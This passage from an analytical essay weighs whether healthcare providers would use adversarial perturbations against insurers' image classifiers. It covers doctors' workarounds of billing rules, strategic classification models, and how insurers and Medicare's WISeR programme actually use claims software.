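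In one of their case studies, image recognition controlled payments. A Chinese government tax office used facial recognition to validate invoices. Fraudsters did attack this check, but they did it by impersonating other people. They obtained photographs of those people, animated them with deepfake software and collected $77 million.

Raff and colleagues also work out when a company should pay for a "robust" model, one that resists adversarial attacks but is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. If an attack costs the company as much as an ordinary mistake, and training costs are ignored, the robust model is worthwhile only if

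$$z < A\,p$$

where $A$ is the ordinary model's accuracy, $p$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ is the accuracy lost by making the model robust. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the company could afford to lose 0.95 percentage points. If only 100 images in a million were attacks, it could afford to lose less than 0.01 points. An insurer that reasoned this way would leave its classifier undefended, which would make an attack easier for anyone who did try one.

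### Six conditions

These objections apply to different parts of the scenario. For a provider to profit from an invisibly altered image, six conditions must all hold:

1. Software makes the decision.
2. It bases the decision on an image.
3. The provider can alter the image after capture.
4. The alteration works on a model whose internals the provider has never seen.
5. No easier fraud would do as well.
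6. The gain exceeds the expected penalty.

Sceptics can doubt that software will decide claims, because Medicare requires a clinician to judge medical necessity. But Medicare restricts automatic denials more tightly than automatic payments, and a cheating provider wants to be paid. Even if software only chose which claims a person should review, fooling it could be worthwhile, because a convincing image might keep a claim from being reviewed.

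Finlayson conceded the most on whether the software will look at images, but still replies with the forecast that payers will adopt diagnostic software. If that forecast is wrong, better attacks will not make the scenario plausible.

The sceptics' argument is weakest on the provider's ability to alter the file. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) still treats malicious use as theoretical and describes attackers who compromise imaging infrastructure or change data in transit. A dermatologist needs to do neither, because the practice takes and stores the photograph. A payer could remove that advantage with a camera that records a digital fingerprint of each image at capture, a safeguard Finlayson and colleagues proposed in 2018.

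The evidence supports sceptics' doubts about attacks on models the attacker cannot inspect. Raff and colleagues cite an evaluation under realistic conditions in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that attacks on commercial cloud services worked less well than research papers had suggested. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 practitioners, concluded that researchers often assume attackers have information they would rarely have, although every type of attack it considered was relevant to some real use of AI. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) criticises an attack on a hospital's detector that would need help from insiders who could bypass the detector anyway.

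One good reply is that an insurer might buy a product also sold to clinics, which would let a practice test its images in private. Researchers defeated an antivirus program in a similar way, because its maker sold it to home users and anyone could study a copy. Another good reply is that a 33% success rate might be enough, because if an altered photograph of a borderline mole did not change the classifier's result, the practice would probably receive an ordinary refusal.

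Lungren objects that easier ways to commit fraud are available. One answer is that they may not stay easy. Raff and colleagues themselves expect adversarial attacks to eventually become the easiest option if companies improve only their conventional security and the accuracy of their models.

Finlayson answered that providers have technical, legal and moral reasons to avoid sending overtly fraudulent images, but thought many of them would be comfortable rotating or rescaling an image, or choosing the most favourable of several. This is believable for selection and rotation, but much less so for calculated noise. A doctor who runs a program to reverse a diagnosis knows what the program is for, and the law on knowing misrepresentation is no more lenient when the change is invisible.

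Finlayson can reply that rotation and selection are also adversarial attacks, and cites Gilmer and colleagues, who define an adversarial example by the attacker's intention rather than the size of the change. That definition makes the prediction much more plausible, but the prediction then no longer depends on the invisible perturbations that made the 2018 experiment famous.

The expected penalty is the last obstacle. An attempt is profitable on average only if

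$$s\,g > d\,F$$

where $s$ is the chance of payment, $g$ the payment, $d$ the chance of getting caught and $F$ the cost of getting caught. Suppose that a removal pays $150 and that getting caught would cost the practice $150,000 in fines and lost business. A false note that always worked would be worth the risk if the chance of detection were below one in 1,000. An altered image that worked a third of the time would need a chance below one in 3,000.

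Invisible noise may well be harder to detect than a false note, which could offset its disadvantages. But it would also be harder to pass off as an honest mistake if an investigator found it.

### Combining the conditions

Six plausible conditions can make an implausible whole. If each had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all six held would be $0.7^6$, or about 12%. But this multiplication is correct only if the conditions have no bearing on one another. The general rule is

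$$P(C_1 \cap \dots \cap C_6) = P(C_1)\,P(C_2 \mid C_1)\cdots P(C_6 \mid C_1 \cap \dots \cap C_5)$$

where each factor after the first is the chance that a condition holds given that all the earlier ones do. Depending on how they are connected, six conditions with a 70% chance each could have a joint probability anywhere from zero to 70%.

Some of the conditions for the attack are linked in ways that support Finlayson's scenario. An insurer that automated decisions on images would probably handle many of them, answer quickly and buy a standard product, all of which would help an attacker learn about the model. It would also have more reason to check patients' identities, which would give an attacker more reason to perturb an image than to substitute another. Multiplying the probabilities of these conditions as if they were independent would then make the scenario look less likely than it is.

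Raff and colleagues observe that the security failures that make an adversarial attack more likely also make many such attacks unnecessary. Someone who can steal an insurer's model may be able to change its decisions directly. Defences against easier fraud can also block adversarial attacks. If the insurer required an app that sent each photograph straight from the camera, a practice would find it difficult to substitute an old file or perturb the new one. The scenario works best against an insurer that checks whether the mole in the photograph belongs to the patient but not whether the file has been altered.

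The first two conditions also differ from the rest because they depend on the insurer and hold for all its providers at once. Suppose an insurer has a 10% chance of letting software decide on images and, if it does, each of its 10,000 practices has a one in 1,000 chance of meeting the other four conditions. The expected number of cheating practices is one, but the most likely number is zero. If the insurer does make the change, the expected number rises to ten. The lack of known cases since 2018 is therefore weak evidence about what providers would do if insurers began to pay based on a classifier's reading.

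## The case that "attack" is the wrong word

If insurers began paying based on a classifier's reading, some providers would manipulate the classifier for money, and others because they thought it was wrong about a patient who needed care. Tom Slee's *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning* (2019), a reply to the *Science* article, argued that the two are often impossible to tell apart, and that treating doctors as the likely attackers means adopting the insurer's point of view.

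### Attacks and workarounds

Slee defines an adversarial attack as an input that someone designs to make a model commit a mistake, and a workaround as an input that someone designs to make it correct one. Applied to the mole, the argument has five steps:

1. Even an accurate classifier makes mistakes.
2. A doctor who thinks the insurer's software is wrong about a mole cannot fix the software. The doctor can ask for an exception, which is slow, or change the input.
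3. Laboratory researchers know the right answer for each test image, so they can say whether a change caused a mistake or corrected one.
4. Doctors and insurers often don't know the right answer, as Finlayson and colleagues themselves said of photographs of moles.
5. The same change to the same photograph is therefore an attack if the mole is harmless and a workaround if it is dangerous, and nobody can say which when the insurer decides.

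Slee's evidence that people use workarounds comes partly from outside medicine. The legal scholar Jennifer Raso studied welfare caseworkers in Ontario after an automated system took over decisions about who was entitled to what. The caseworkers learned to enter clients' details in ways that produced the decisions they thought right. American doctors can formally appeal instead when a payer refuses prior authorization. In an American Medical Association survey of 1,000 doctors in December 2025, only 31% said they always do, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Denials, delays and burdens keep growing*.

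The fourth step holds only for borderline cases. Slee suggests that the problem is much wider, because in a model with thousands of inputs nearly every image lies close to a boundary between categories. But an image can lie close to the model's boundary without being medically ambiguous. A tiny perturbation can push an image of a plainly harmless mole across that boundary, and any dermatologist would still know that the new answer was wrong.

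The argument also depends on defining the two terms by the true diagnosis. A workaround could instead be defined as an input shaped to give the answer its user believes is right. The difference would then depend on what the doctor believes, and would exist even when the diagnosis is uncertain. What a provider knew matters in fraud law too. But an insurer cannot see what a doctor believes, so Slee's practical problem remains.

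The choice of word matters most for enforcement. Finlayson and colleagues proposed a safeguard that takes a digital fingerprint of each image or record at capture. Slee objected that this would stop workarounds as well as attacks. Doctors, Slee argued, would lose room for judgement and become supervised data-entry technicians, with no way to push back when an insurer's software was set to minimise payments.

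This objection overstates what a fingerprint would do to images. A dermatologist could still choose the angle, take another photograph, describe the mole in words or appeal. It is stronger for written records, which doctors have honest reasons to revise after the first draft.

Slee also criticised the article for favouring what Finlayson and colleagues call the "procrastination principle", leaving some problems until they arise. Slee worried that hospitals and insurers would install the software without counting the later cost of policing it, which would make automated diagnosis look cheaper than it is. Finlayson and colleagues were more equivocal than Slee's criticism suggests. They treated when to act as an open question, opposed holding back useful algorithms until they were secure, and recommended some modest defences in the meantime.

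### Two examples from *Science*

Finlayson and colleagues gave a real example of conduct that is hard to call an attack. The Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors on its website not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because payers were likely to refuse that combination. Metabolic syndrome is a cluster of conditions, such as high blood pressure, that raise the risk of heart disease and diabetes. The society recommended billing for the individual conditions instead.

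Every code on the revised claim is true. The doctor has replaced one true code with others that describe the same patient in more detail. Finlayson and colleagues placed this in a "gray zone" because it arguably helps patients get coverage but can achieve the same result as upcoding.

In their second example, which is hypothetical, an insurer uses a model to refuse opioid prescriptions when a risk score is too high. A doctor is certain that a patient desperately needs OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, and types into the record a pattern of codes or phrases calculated to guarantee approval.

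In the article's illustration, the doctor changes "back pain" to "lumbago" and "alcohol abuse" to "alcohol dependence", and the patient's risk falls from high to low. The first change is harmless, because lumbago is another word for low back pain. The second would change the medical content of the record, because psychiatrists long treated alcohol dependence as a separate and more serious diagnosis than alcohol abuse.

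Under Slee's definitions, the doctor's act is a workaround if the patient can take the drug safely and an attack if the risk score was right. The doctor could be certain and still be wrong, and a mistake would hurt the patient most.

### How often doctors bend the rules

The best-known evidence comes from *Physician manipulation of reimbursement rules for patients* (Wynia and colleagues, 2000), which reports a 1998 survey of a random national sample of 1,124 practising doctors. Of the 720 who replied, 39% said they had used at least one of three tactics "sometimes" or more often in the past year to get coverage for care they considered necessary. According to Relias Media's *Study: MDs misrepresent symptoms for payment*, 28% had exaggerated how ill a patient was, 24% had changed a billing diagnosis, and 10% had reported signs or symptoms that the patient did not have.

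Compared with doctors who rarely or never did these things, those who did had 3.67 times the odds of believing that "gaming the system" was necessary for good care. They also had 2.44 times the odds of having had patients ask them to deceive insurers, and 1.69 times the odds of feeling pressed for time. Fifty-four percent said they used the tactics more often than they had five years earlier.

Worry about prosecution made no detectable difference, which casts some doubt on the assumption that penalties would deter doctors from altering images. But doctors who bend the rules may worry more because they do so, which could hide a real deterrent effect. Some doctors may also have understated what they did because they were afraid to admit to fraud.

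Later surveys have asked mostly about attitudes. Medscape, a medical news site, asked doctors whether they would ever upcode or overstate a patient's condition to get treatment covered. The share who said yes rose from 17% in 2010 to 25% in 2014, according to Becker's Spine Review's *Are more physicians upcoding or overstating a condition to achieve coverage today?* In Medscape's 2018 survey, 78% said doing so would never be warranted, though one family doctor said "the coding is often ambiguous" (Advisory Board, 2018). The Hospitalist (2023) reported the same figure for cardiologists in a newer survey, with 9% finding the practice acceptable and 13% answering "it depends". Doctors may disapprove of something and still do it occasionally, so these answers do not show that the conduct Wynia and colleagues measured has become rarer.

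Sympathy for such deception depends on what is at stake. A 1999 study that Apgar summarised in *Tips from Other Journals* found that doctors were more willing to support it in life-threatening cases than for cosmetic care. The dermatologist who disguises cosmetic removals as necessary ones would have little claim to sympathy. The public may be more tolerant than doctors. UChicago Medicine's *Study shows public support for doctors who deceive insurers* describes a survey in which 700 prospective jurors in Philadelphia read about a patient refused either heart surgery or a back scan. About 26% approved of misrepresenting the facts, compared with 11% of doctors given the same cases.

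Interviews with doctors show the difference between uncertainty and falsehood more clearly. For a Yale medical thesis, *When and Why Physicians Deceive* (2003), David Geist interviewed 24 doctors around New Haven, and almost all described deceiving payers. One oncologist treated a smoker whose cancer had spread from an unknown site, and called it lung cancer so that the payer would cover a particular drug. "It might be, but it might not be," the oncologist told Geist.

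That is close to Slee's ideal case, because nobody knew the right answer. A surgeon gave Geist a different kind of example. Some insurers would pay for removing a tumour in an operating room only if it was larger than 3 centimetres. The surgeon thought a tumour of about 2.5 centimetres was unsafe to remove in the office, and so recorded it as 3. The measurement was false, though the surgeon may well have been right about what the patient needed.

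### A game between payer and provider

Slee recommended studying medical billing as a game in which each side responds to the other. Computer scientists had already developed a theory of such games. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes two players called Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting inputs. Contestant sees the rule and may change an input before submitting it, but each change has a cost. Jury wants to classify the original input correctly, while Contestant wants to be accepted at the lowest cost.

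Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that favours applicants from homes with many books, because the number of books predicts success. Once parents know this, they can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues define gaming as gaining an unintended advantage by methods that are neither dishonest nor against the rules. The Endocrine Society's advice fits that definition, but the surgeon's false measurement does not. The mathematics does not distinguish between the two, because it includes only the cost of a change.

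If approval is worth 1 and refusal 0, Contestant's best response is

$$\Delta(x)=\arg\max_{x'}\big(f(x')-c(x,x')\big)$$

where $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the submitted one, $f(x')$ the decision and $c(x,x')$ the cost of the change. A doctor who follows this rule manipulates only when doing so turns a refusal into an approval and costs less than the approval is worth.

A payer that expects this can demand a higher score. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measured what that does to people who deserve approval. They defined the social burden of a rule as

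$$\mathcal{B}_{+}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x':\,f(x')=1}c(x,x')\;\Big|\;y=1\Big]$$

Social burden is the minimum cost of the changes a deserving person ($y=1$) must make to be accepted, averaged over all such people. If reaching a higher score always costs more, social burden provably rises whenever a decision-maker becomes more accurate by raising the acceptance threshold to counter manipulation.

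Suppose a score gives the probability that a patient needs a treatment, and the payer approves the treatment at 0.5 or above. Providers can raise any score by up to 0.2, so patients with true scores as low as 0.3 can get the treatment. The payer responds by raising the threshold to 0.7.

| True score | Bar at 0.5, honest doctor | Bar at 0.5, doctor manipulates | Bar at 0.7, honest doctor | Bar at 0.7, doctor manipulates |
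|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Refused | Approved | Refused | Refused |
| 0.6 | Approved | Approved | Refused | Approved |
| 0.8 | Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved |

If every doctor manipulates, the new bar approves exactly the patients the payer originally wanted to approve, those with true scores of 0.5 or higher. But the payer now refuses a patient at 0.6 whose doctor is honest. Among 100 patients at 0.6, 60 need the treatment, and the payer approves only those whose doctors manipulate.

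The higher bar may not make the payer more accurate. Take 100 patients at 0.4 and 100 at 0.6, and let $m$ be the share of doctors who manipulate. If wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals count equally, the payer makes $80+20m$ mistakes with the bar at 0.5 and $100-20m$ with the bar at 0.7. Raising the bar therefore improves accuracy only if more than half of doctors manipulate. At 39%, the share in the 1998 survey, mistakes would rise from about 88 to about 92. A payer that cared only about spending would still prefer the higher bar, because it would approve 100 fewer treatments.

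Milli and colleagues also showed that if one group finds manipulation harder than another, a stricter standard can widen the gap between them. They used credit score data, but a small clinic without billing specialists could be at a similar disadvantage compared with a large hospital.

*Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes outside attacks on data from manipulation that a payment rule itself encourages. It studies Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers more for sicker patients, which gives them a reason to exaggerate illness. Here the rule is gamed by insurers, the same kind of company that Slee accuses of casting doctors as attackers. Kaur and colleagues found that dropping a diagnosis from the payment formula just because it is easy to exaggerate is generally not the best response. Such a diagnosis may be worth keeping if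 it predicts costs well and the other diagnoses in the formula are about as easy to exaggerate.

### Fraud, false records and the insurer's interests

Some conduct is fraud whatever the payer does. Finlayson and colleagues wrote that adding calculated noise to a diagnostic image would be "overt fraud". Some of the doctors Geist interviewed had also acted for money. One discovered that the practice's staff had been billing some services at too high a level and corrected the method for future claims but not the old claims, and uncertainty about a diagnosis could not excuse that.

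Motives are often mixed, since a doctor paid for each service earns more when an insurer approves treatment the patient really needs. No one can measure sincerity from a claim, but analysts can sometimes estimate how much of a provider's or insurer's data is false. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025) does this using the fact that only a real illness has later effects.

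Suppose an illness raises the yearly risk of hospital admission by 10 percentage points in records that nobody had a reason to falsify. Among one insurer's members, those recorded as having the illness have a risk only 7 points higher than similar members without it. If the illness has the same effect in both populations and the insurer records every true case, about 30% of the recorded diagnoses are false. Zapzalka and colleagues tested a more general version of this calculation on Medicare data. The method estimates the share of diagnoses that are false but cannot show which ones, so it answers Slee only for a whole population.

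False records can also harm the patients they are meant to help. A paediatrician told Geist that an asthma diagnosis might later keep a child out of the armed forces or make life insurance hard to get, and so avoided recording it until a child had needed intensive care. A diagnosis that a doctor exaggerates to win coverage could cause a patient similar problems later, and another doctor might base treatment on it. Geist adds that secret rule-bending helps patients haphazardly, because those with honest doctors go without, and that it leaves the rule that caused the problem in place.

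Slee's charge that the *Science* article favours payers is only partly fair. Finlayson and colleagues wrote that payers seek to minimise reimbursement, which Slee acknowledges, and that a wish to provide good care could motivate many adversarial attacks. In the eye disease example in their 2018 preprint, the insurer is the one that cheats. The stored fingerprint that Slee opposes would help to catch that insurer, because the image it ran through the classifier would no longer match the one the clinic took.

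## Do machines decide claims, and do they look at images?

Software has decided most American medical claims on its own for well over a decade, and it does this by comparing codes. Managed Healthcare Executive, citing the health insurers' trade association AHIP, reported that insurers auto-adjudicated 37% of claims in 2002, 75% in 2009 and 79% in 2011. The share has probably grown since then as paper claims have become rarer. Most claims therefore meet the first of the six conditions for a profitable image attack, that software makes the decision. Almost none meet the second, that the software bases its decision on an image, because an ordinary claim contains no image.

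Few denials are for reasons an image could settle. A dermatologist whose claim is denied over a missing form, for example, gains nothing by making a mole look more alarming in a picture. According to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, insurers on the federal marketplace HealthCare.gov denied 19% of claims from in-network providers that year. They attributed 25% of those denials to administrative reasons and only 5% to a lack of medical necessity, so they denied about one in-network claim in 100 for lack of medical necessity. The true number could be higher, because insurers put 36% of denials under "other".

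An image is more likely to matter in prior authorization, which most treatments do not need. In AHIP's (2025) survey of private Medicare plans, 93% of claims for medical services required no prior approval. People still send many prior authorization requests by fax, phone or post. Providers and payers handled only 40% of prior authorizations electronically in 2024, up from 31% in 2022 (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026).

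### Two algorithms in court

The best-known disputes over insurers' software involve programs that do not look at images. Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checks whether the diagnosis code on a claim is one Cigna accepts for the billed procedure. If it is not, a company doctor signs the denial. A California lawsuit alleges that the system let doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). Potter is a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry.

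No doctor could open a patient's file at that speed. If the allegation is true, even a perfectly forged scan would not have changed a PxDx denial, while a different diagnosis code might have prevented it. It would also mean that requiring a doctor's signature does not ensure that a doctor has considered the case.

UnitedHealth's nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. It compares facts such as the patient's age, diagnosis and physical function with a database of about six million earlier patients. The lead plaintiff in the suit against the company is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke a leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for most of the following year.

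According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials, and about 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. Of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate would be weak evidence about the other 99,800 denials. The widely repeated "90% error rate" is therefore not an estimate of how often the algorithm is wrong.

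UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. But according to internal documents that Potter cites, naviHealth, the subsidiary that built it, set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. Under such a rule, a person makes each decision but has little freedom to depart from the software's prediction.

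None of this has yet led to a judgment on the facts. The UnitedHealth case, filed in November 2023, has survived a major challenge, and in March 2026 a federal judge ordered the company to hand over documents about the algorithm, according to *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026). Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a nearly identical class action. In late September 2026 all three insurers were still defending themselves.

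### What insurers tell regulators

In October 2024, regulators in sixteen states sent large health insurers a compulsory survey on their use of AI, and 93 companies answered. The results are in the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*. Of the 76 companies that sold individual health plans, 52 were using, planning or exploring AI to review prior authorization requests for approval, including 29 that already had it in operation. Only nine were using, planning or exploring AI for denials, including four that had it in operation.

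*2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, a memo by the Pennsylvania insurance commissioner (Humphreys, 2025), reports similar results for employers' plans. Among insurers of large groups, 45 reported an interest in AI for approvals and five in AI for denials. The memo also reports that 29 individual-market insurers were using, planning or exploring automatic decisions on claims that did not look fraudulent. Such a system gives a dishonest provider a reason to submit claims that the fraud model won't flag.

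In written answers, one of the companies described a Cohere Health product that turns faxed and scanned documents into structured data and picks out facts such as the reason for a treatment. Fixed rules can then approve the request. A separate Cohere model compares the patient with past cases that clinicians reviewed, estimates the probability that the treatment is medically necessary, and approves the request if the probability is high enough. Other insurers use AI to find relevant passages in a record or check whether it is complete.

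No answer about claims, prior authorization or outside vendors in the individual market mentions software that interprets scans or photographs. The regulators' definition of AI included image recognition, so an insurer that used it had a reason to report it. But the regulators did not ask specifically about medical images or survey separate dental insurance, and the answers are nearly two years old.

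Full automation seemed limited at the time. Of 84 companies asked what share of their algorithms acted without human intervention, 54 answered none and 21 answered 5%. These answers are compatible with widespread automatic approval, because a company that runs dozens of algorithms may use only one to approve requests, and that one could decide a large share of cases.

### Medicare's WISeR trial

Medicare began its own experiment, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, in January 2026. Six technology companies review requests for certain treatments that CMS associates with waste and fraud, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. Each company covers one state (Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas or Washington), and the trial is scheduled to run through 2031. In *Examining the Potential Impact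 of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, KFF expected a modest effect in the first year because these treatments account for a small share of Medicare spending.

CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* tells providers to send visit notes, treatment history and "relevant lab or imaging results" where needed. An imaging result can be a radiologist's written report, so this does not show that the companies receive scans, let alone that software interprets them. EFF (2026), a digital rights group that sued for the programme's records, wrote that little is known about the AI systems the companies use.

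A clinician must review every refusal. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) instructs the companies to conduct this medical review before they refuse a request, but it requires no review before an approval, and CMS wants "auto-approvals" wherever possible. The guide also tells the companies to use both technology and clinicians to process requests, so a company may choose to have a person check approvals too.

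A provider may skip prior authorization, but Medicare's contractor then suspends the claim, and the same company reviews the records before payment. A dishonest provider therefore cannot avoid the review by treating the patient first.

WISeR would give an attacker better feedback than most payers do. A company that refuses a request must explain its decision in detail, and the provider may resubmit the request without limit. But answers normally take up to three days. At that pace, a provider could make about 40 attempts in 120 days, after which CMS treats a further attempt as a new request for payment purposes. A black-box attack might need 1,000 queries, which would take more than eight years on a single request. A clinician would also have to review each unsuccessful attempt.

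CMS pays the companies a share of the money their refusals save, which gives them a financial reason to avoid unjustified approvals. EFF argues that this also encourages wrongful refusals, and found that poor quality scores reduce a company's payments by only 5% to 10%. The same incentive would motivate a company to find altered images, if it knew to look for them.

Early results suggest that refusals are common. In records that EFF obtained, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix, which covers Washington state, refused more than it approved. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a *Washington Post* report that about 62% of requests in Texas received initial approval, rising to 84% after a physician's review. Physicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that had not been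 approved at first.

The remaining 16% is close to the usual range. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* found that private Medicare plans refused 12% of standard requests in 2025, and marketplace insurers refused 18%. The comparison is rough because CMS chose treatments for WISeR that it already considered suspect. Better data may follow. Becker's Payer Issues' *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* quotes the lawmakers' complaint that CMS had "not yet released comprehensive data". A June letter from Rep. DelBene's office (2026) asked how many requests were approved, refused and dismissed in each state.

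According to a document about Ohio, Innovaccer, the company responsible for the state, warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was not ready. It said it would automatically approve every request until the software worked fully. If it did so, fraudulent requests would also have been approved during that period.

### The promise of instant approval

Private insurers have promised to automate more approvals too. In AHIP's *Improving Prior Authorization for Patients & Providers* (2025), they pledged to answer more electronic requests in near real time and to continue medical review of requests they do not approve. CMS describes the goal of the wider pledge as real-time approvals for most requests by 2027. In practice, real-time approval means approval by software, because no nurse can read a patient's file in seconds.

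This makes the forecast of Finlayson and colleagues more plausible than it was in 2019, but it is still unclear whether the software will analyze images. An insurer that wants to approve a scan-dependent treatment instantly could buy a program that interprets the scan. It could also accept the radiologist's written report, which software can already read, or stop asking for evidence from doctors whose requests it nearly always approves. CMS plans a version of this last option for WISeR, exempting providers who consistently meet its criteria. Both alternatives would be cheaper than building an image classifier for every treatment, and would leave an attacker no such classifier to fool.

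### Dental insurance

Dentistry is the closest existing match to the scenario. Dentists routinely take X-rays, insurers often ask for them as evidence for expensive work, and several companies sell insurers software to help judge those claims.

Pearl, one of these companies, announced a product called Claims Approval in about 2020. The software looks for defects in the X-rays and scans that a dentist submits, and compares them with the insurer's rules for a valid claim. It then rates each claim as strong, moderate or weak, approves the strongest automatically, and sends the rest to people. Finlayson and colleagues had predicted something very close to this in *Science* a year earlier.

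Pearl also sells a product that makes a digital fingerprint of each submitted image and searches earlier claims for duplicates. An insurer that used both products would automate approval and make it risky to reuse an image from an earlier claim. Finlayson and colleagues expected cheats to turn to perturbation under these conditions. However, a dentist could still submit another patient's X-ray that no insurer had seen.

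Pearl said in its announcement that several national dental insurers had tested its software, but did not name them or give the share of claims that the software approves. This sales document shows that the product existed, but not that insurers came to rely on it.

In *Dental AI for Insurers*, the competitor Overjet describes a more modest role for its software, which helps an insurer's clinical reviewers. The company claims that the software speeds up decisions fivefold and cuts administrative work by 90%. John Campbell, dental director at the insurer Principal, says there that AI has shortened reviews and reduced the differences between reviewers. Overjet does not mention automatic approval. Because a reviewer also looks at the X-ray, invisible noise carries the risk that Zhou and colleagues described for mammograms: the software might mark decay on a tooth that looks healthy to the reviewer.

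The clearest account of software in daily use concerns Delta Dental of Michigan, though the software's maker, NovoDynamics, published it. According to *Delta Dental of Michigan Clinicians Confirm NovoHealth Dental AI Achieves Exceptional Accuracy*, the insurer has used NovoHealth Dental since 2023 to screen claims for scaling and root planing, a deep cleaning below the gum line for people with gum disease. The software sends clinicians the claims that look least justified. The insurer's chief science officer said its accuracy made "a very compelling case" for using it to help choose which claims to review.

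Dentists commonly support a claim for deep cleaning with X-rays that show bone loss, but NovoDynamics does not say in the announcement whether its software reads them. According to the company, dental insurers need a qualified clinician to deny a claim on clinical grounds, but they receive far more claims than their clinicians can read. Before the software, they usually made spot checks and paid some unjustified claims without anyone noticing.

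That history affects how much a dentist could gain by fooling the software. Suppose clinicians can review one claim in ten. If they pick claims at random, an unjustified claim has a 10% chance of being reviewed. If software picks the claims and catches 80% of the unjustified ones, the chance rises to 80%. A dentist who could always fool the software would reduce it to zero, which is lower than before the insurer bought the software. The insurer could prevent this by keeping some reviews random, since altering an X-ray can't affect a random draw.

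Dental claims also lack the pathologist's report that weakened the mole example. Drilling out decay removes the best evidence that it was there, so an altered X-ray of a healthy tooth might be hard to disprove once the dentist has fitted a crown. But a second X-ray could still show whether a patient has bone loss from gum disease. In either case, the gain per patient is usually small because most American dental plans cap annual payments per patient.

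The number of dental insurers using such tools is unclear. DataSpring's *2025 CAQH Index Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chartbook Module* (2025) reports that half of dental plans used AI in 2025. One plan, apparently a dental one, listed "X-ray analysis" among its uses and rated it more accurate than work done without AI. But the percentages suggest that only about three dental plans answered the detailed questions. No insurer in these accounts describes paying claims based solely on software's reading of an X-ray.

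Dentists are adopting the technology too. Among dental practices that used AI, 44% told DataSpring they used it to read diagnostic tests such as X-rays, compared with 9% of medical practices. If a dentist's software came from the insurer's supplier, the dentist might be able to see how a similar model read an X-ray before sending it to the insurer.

### India's public scheme

India's AB PM-JAY, a public scheme that pays for hospital care, covers more than 1,900 treatment packages. Hospitals submit X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans as evidence for their claims when the scheme's treatment guidelines call for them. Hospitals therefore control the image files, and some have already submitted the same image for different patients. The scheme has mostly lacked software to decide claims.

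*PMJAY Auto Adjudication Hackathon*, from the Indian government's AI programme, IndiaAI, describes claim decisions as "largely manual". The National Health Authority, which runs the PMJAY scheme, has built software that auto-adjudicates claims for some high-volume packages. According to IndiaAI, the authority has struggled to extend automation across many treatments and document formats. IndiaAI does not say whether the existing software uses images.

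To find better tools, the authority held a contest in spring 2026 with three tasks. The first was to sort hospital documents and check them against the treatment guidelines. The second was to read medical images, compare them with the hospital's reports, and check that both fitted the condition, stage and dates on the claim. The third was to detect forged documents from signs such as mismatched fonts, inconsistent metadata and spliced images. Contestants received data on 14 April and had until 27 April to submit their work.

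The image task called for an "assistive" tool to help human adjudicators understand what an image contained, not one that could approve a claim. A hospital that altered a scan would also have to keep it consistent with the written report and the dates.

The government honoured the winners in May. Eastern Mirror (2026) reported that officials spoke of the tools' potential to transform claims decisions, but it mentioned no deployment. Winners could be considered for further work with the authority worth up to 5 million rupees, so the tools were still prototypes. If the authority adopted one nationally, the same model would assess scans from hospitals across the country, and a method that fooled it once could be useful to many of those hospitals.

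### Software may approve, but a person must refuse

Across these systems, software has much more freedom to approve than to refuse.

| System | What the software reads | Can it approve alone? | Can it refuse alone? | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US claims software | Codes, dates and identifiers | Yes | Yes, though Medicare allows it only under a clear written policy | Staff or clinicians, if the software suspends the claim |
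| Cigna's PxDx | Procedure and diagnosis codes | Apparently, if the codes match | No, but doctors allegedly sign without reading the file | Company doctors |
| UnitedHealth's nH Predict | Facts about the patient | No, it predicts days of care | Disputed in court | Company staff |
| WISeR companies | Medical records; use of scans unknown | Yes | No | Clinicians, for every refusal |
| Pearl Claims Approval | Dental X-rays and scans | Yes, for the strongest claims | No | The insurer's reviewers |
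| Overjet | Dental X-rays | Not stated | Not stated | The insurer's clinical reviewers |
| NovoHealth Dental | Dental claims; use of X-rays not stated | Claims it does not flag can avoid clinical review | No | The insurer's clinicians |
| AB PM-JAY's own software | Not stated | Yes, for some packages | Not stated | Human adjudicators, for most claims |
| AB PM-JAY contest tools | X-rays, CT and MRI scans | No, they are prototypes that assist | No | Human adjudicators |

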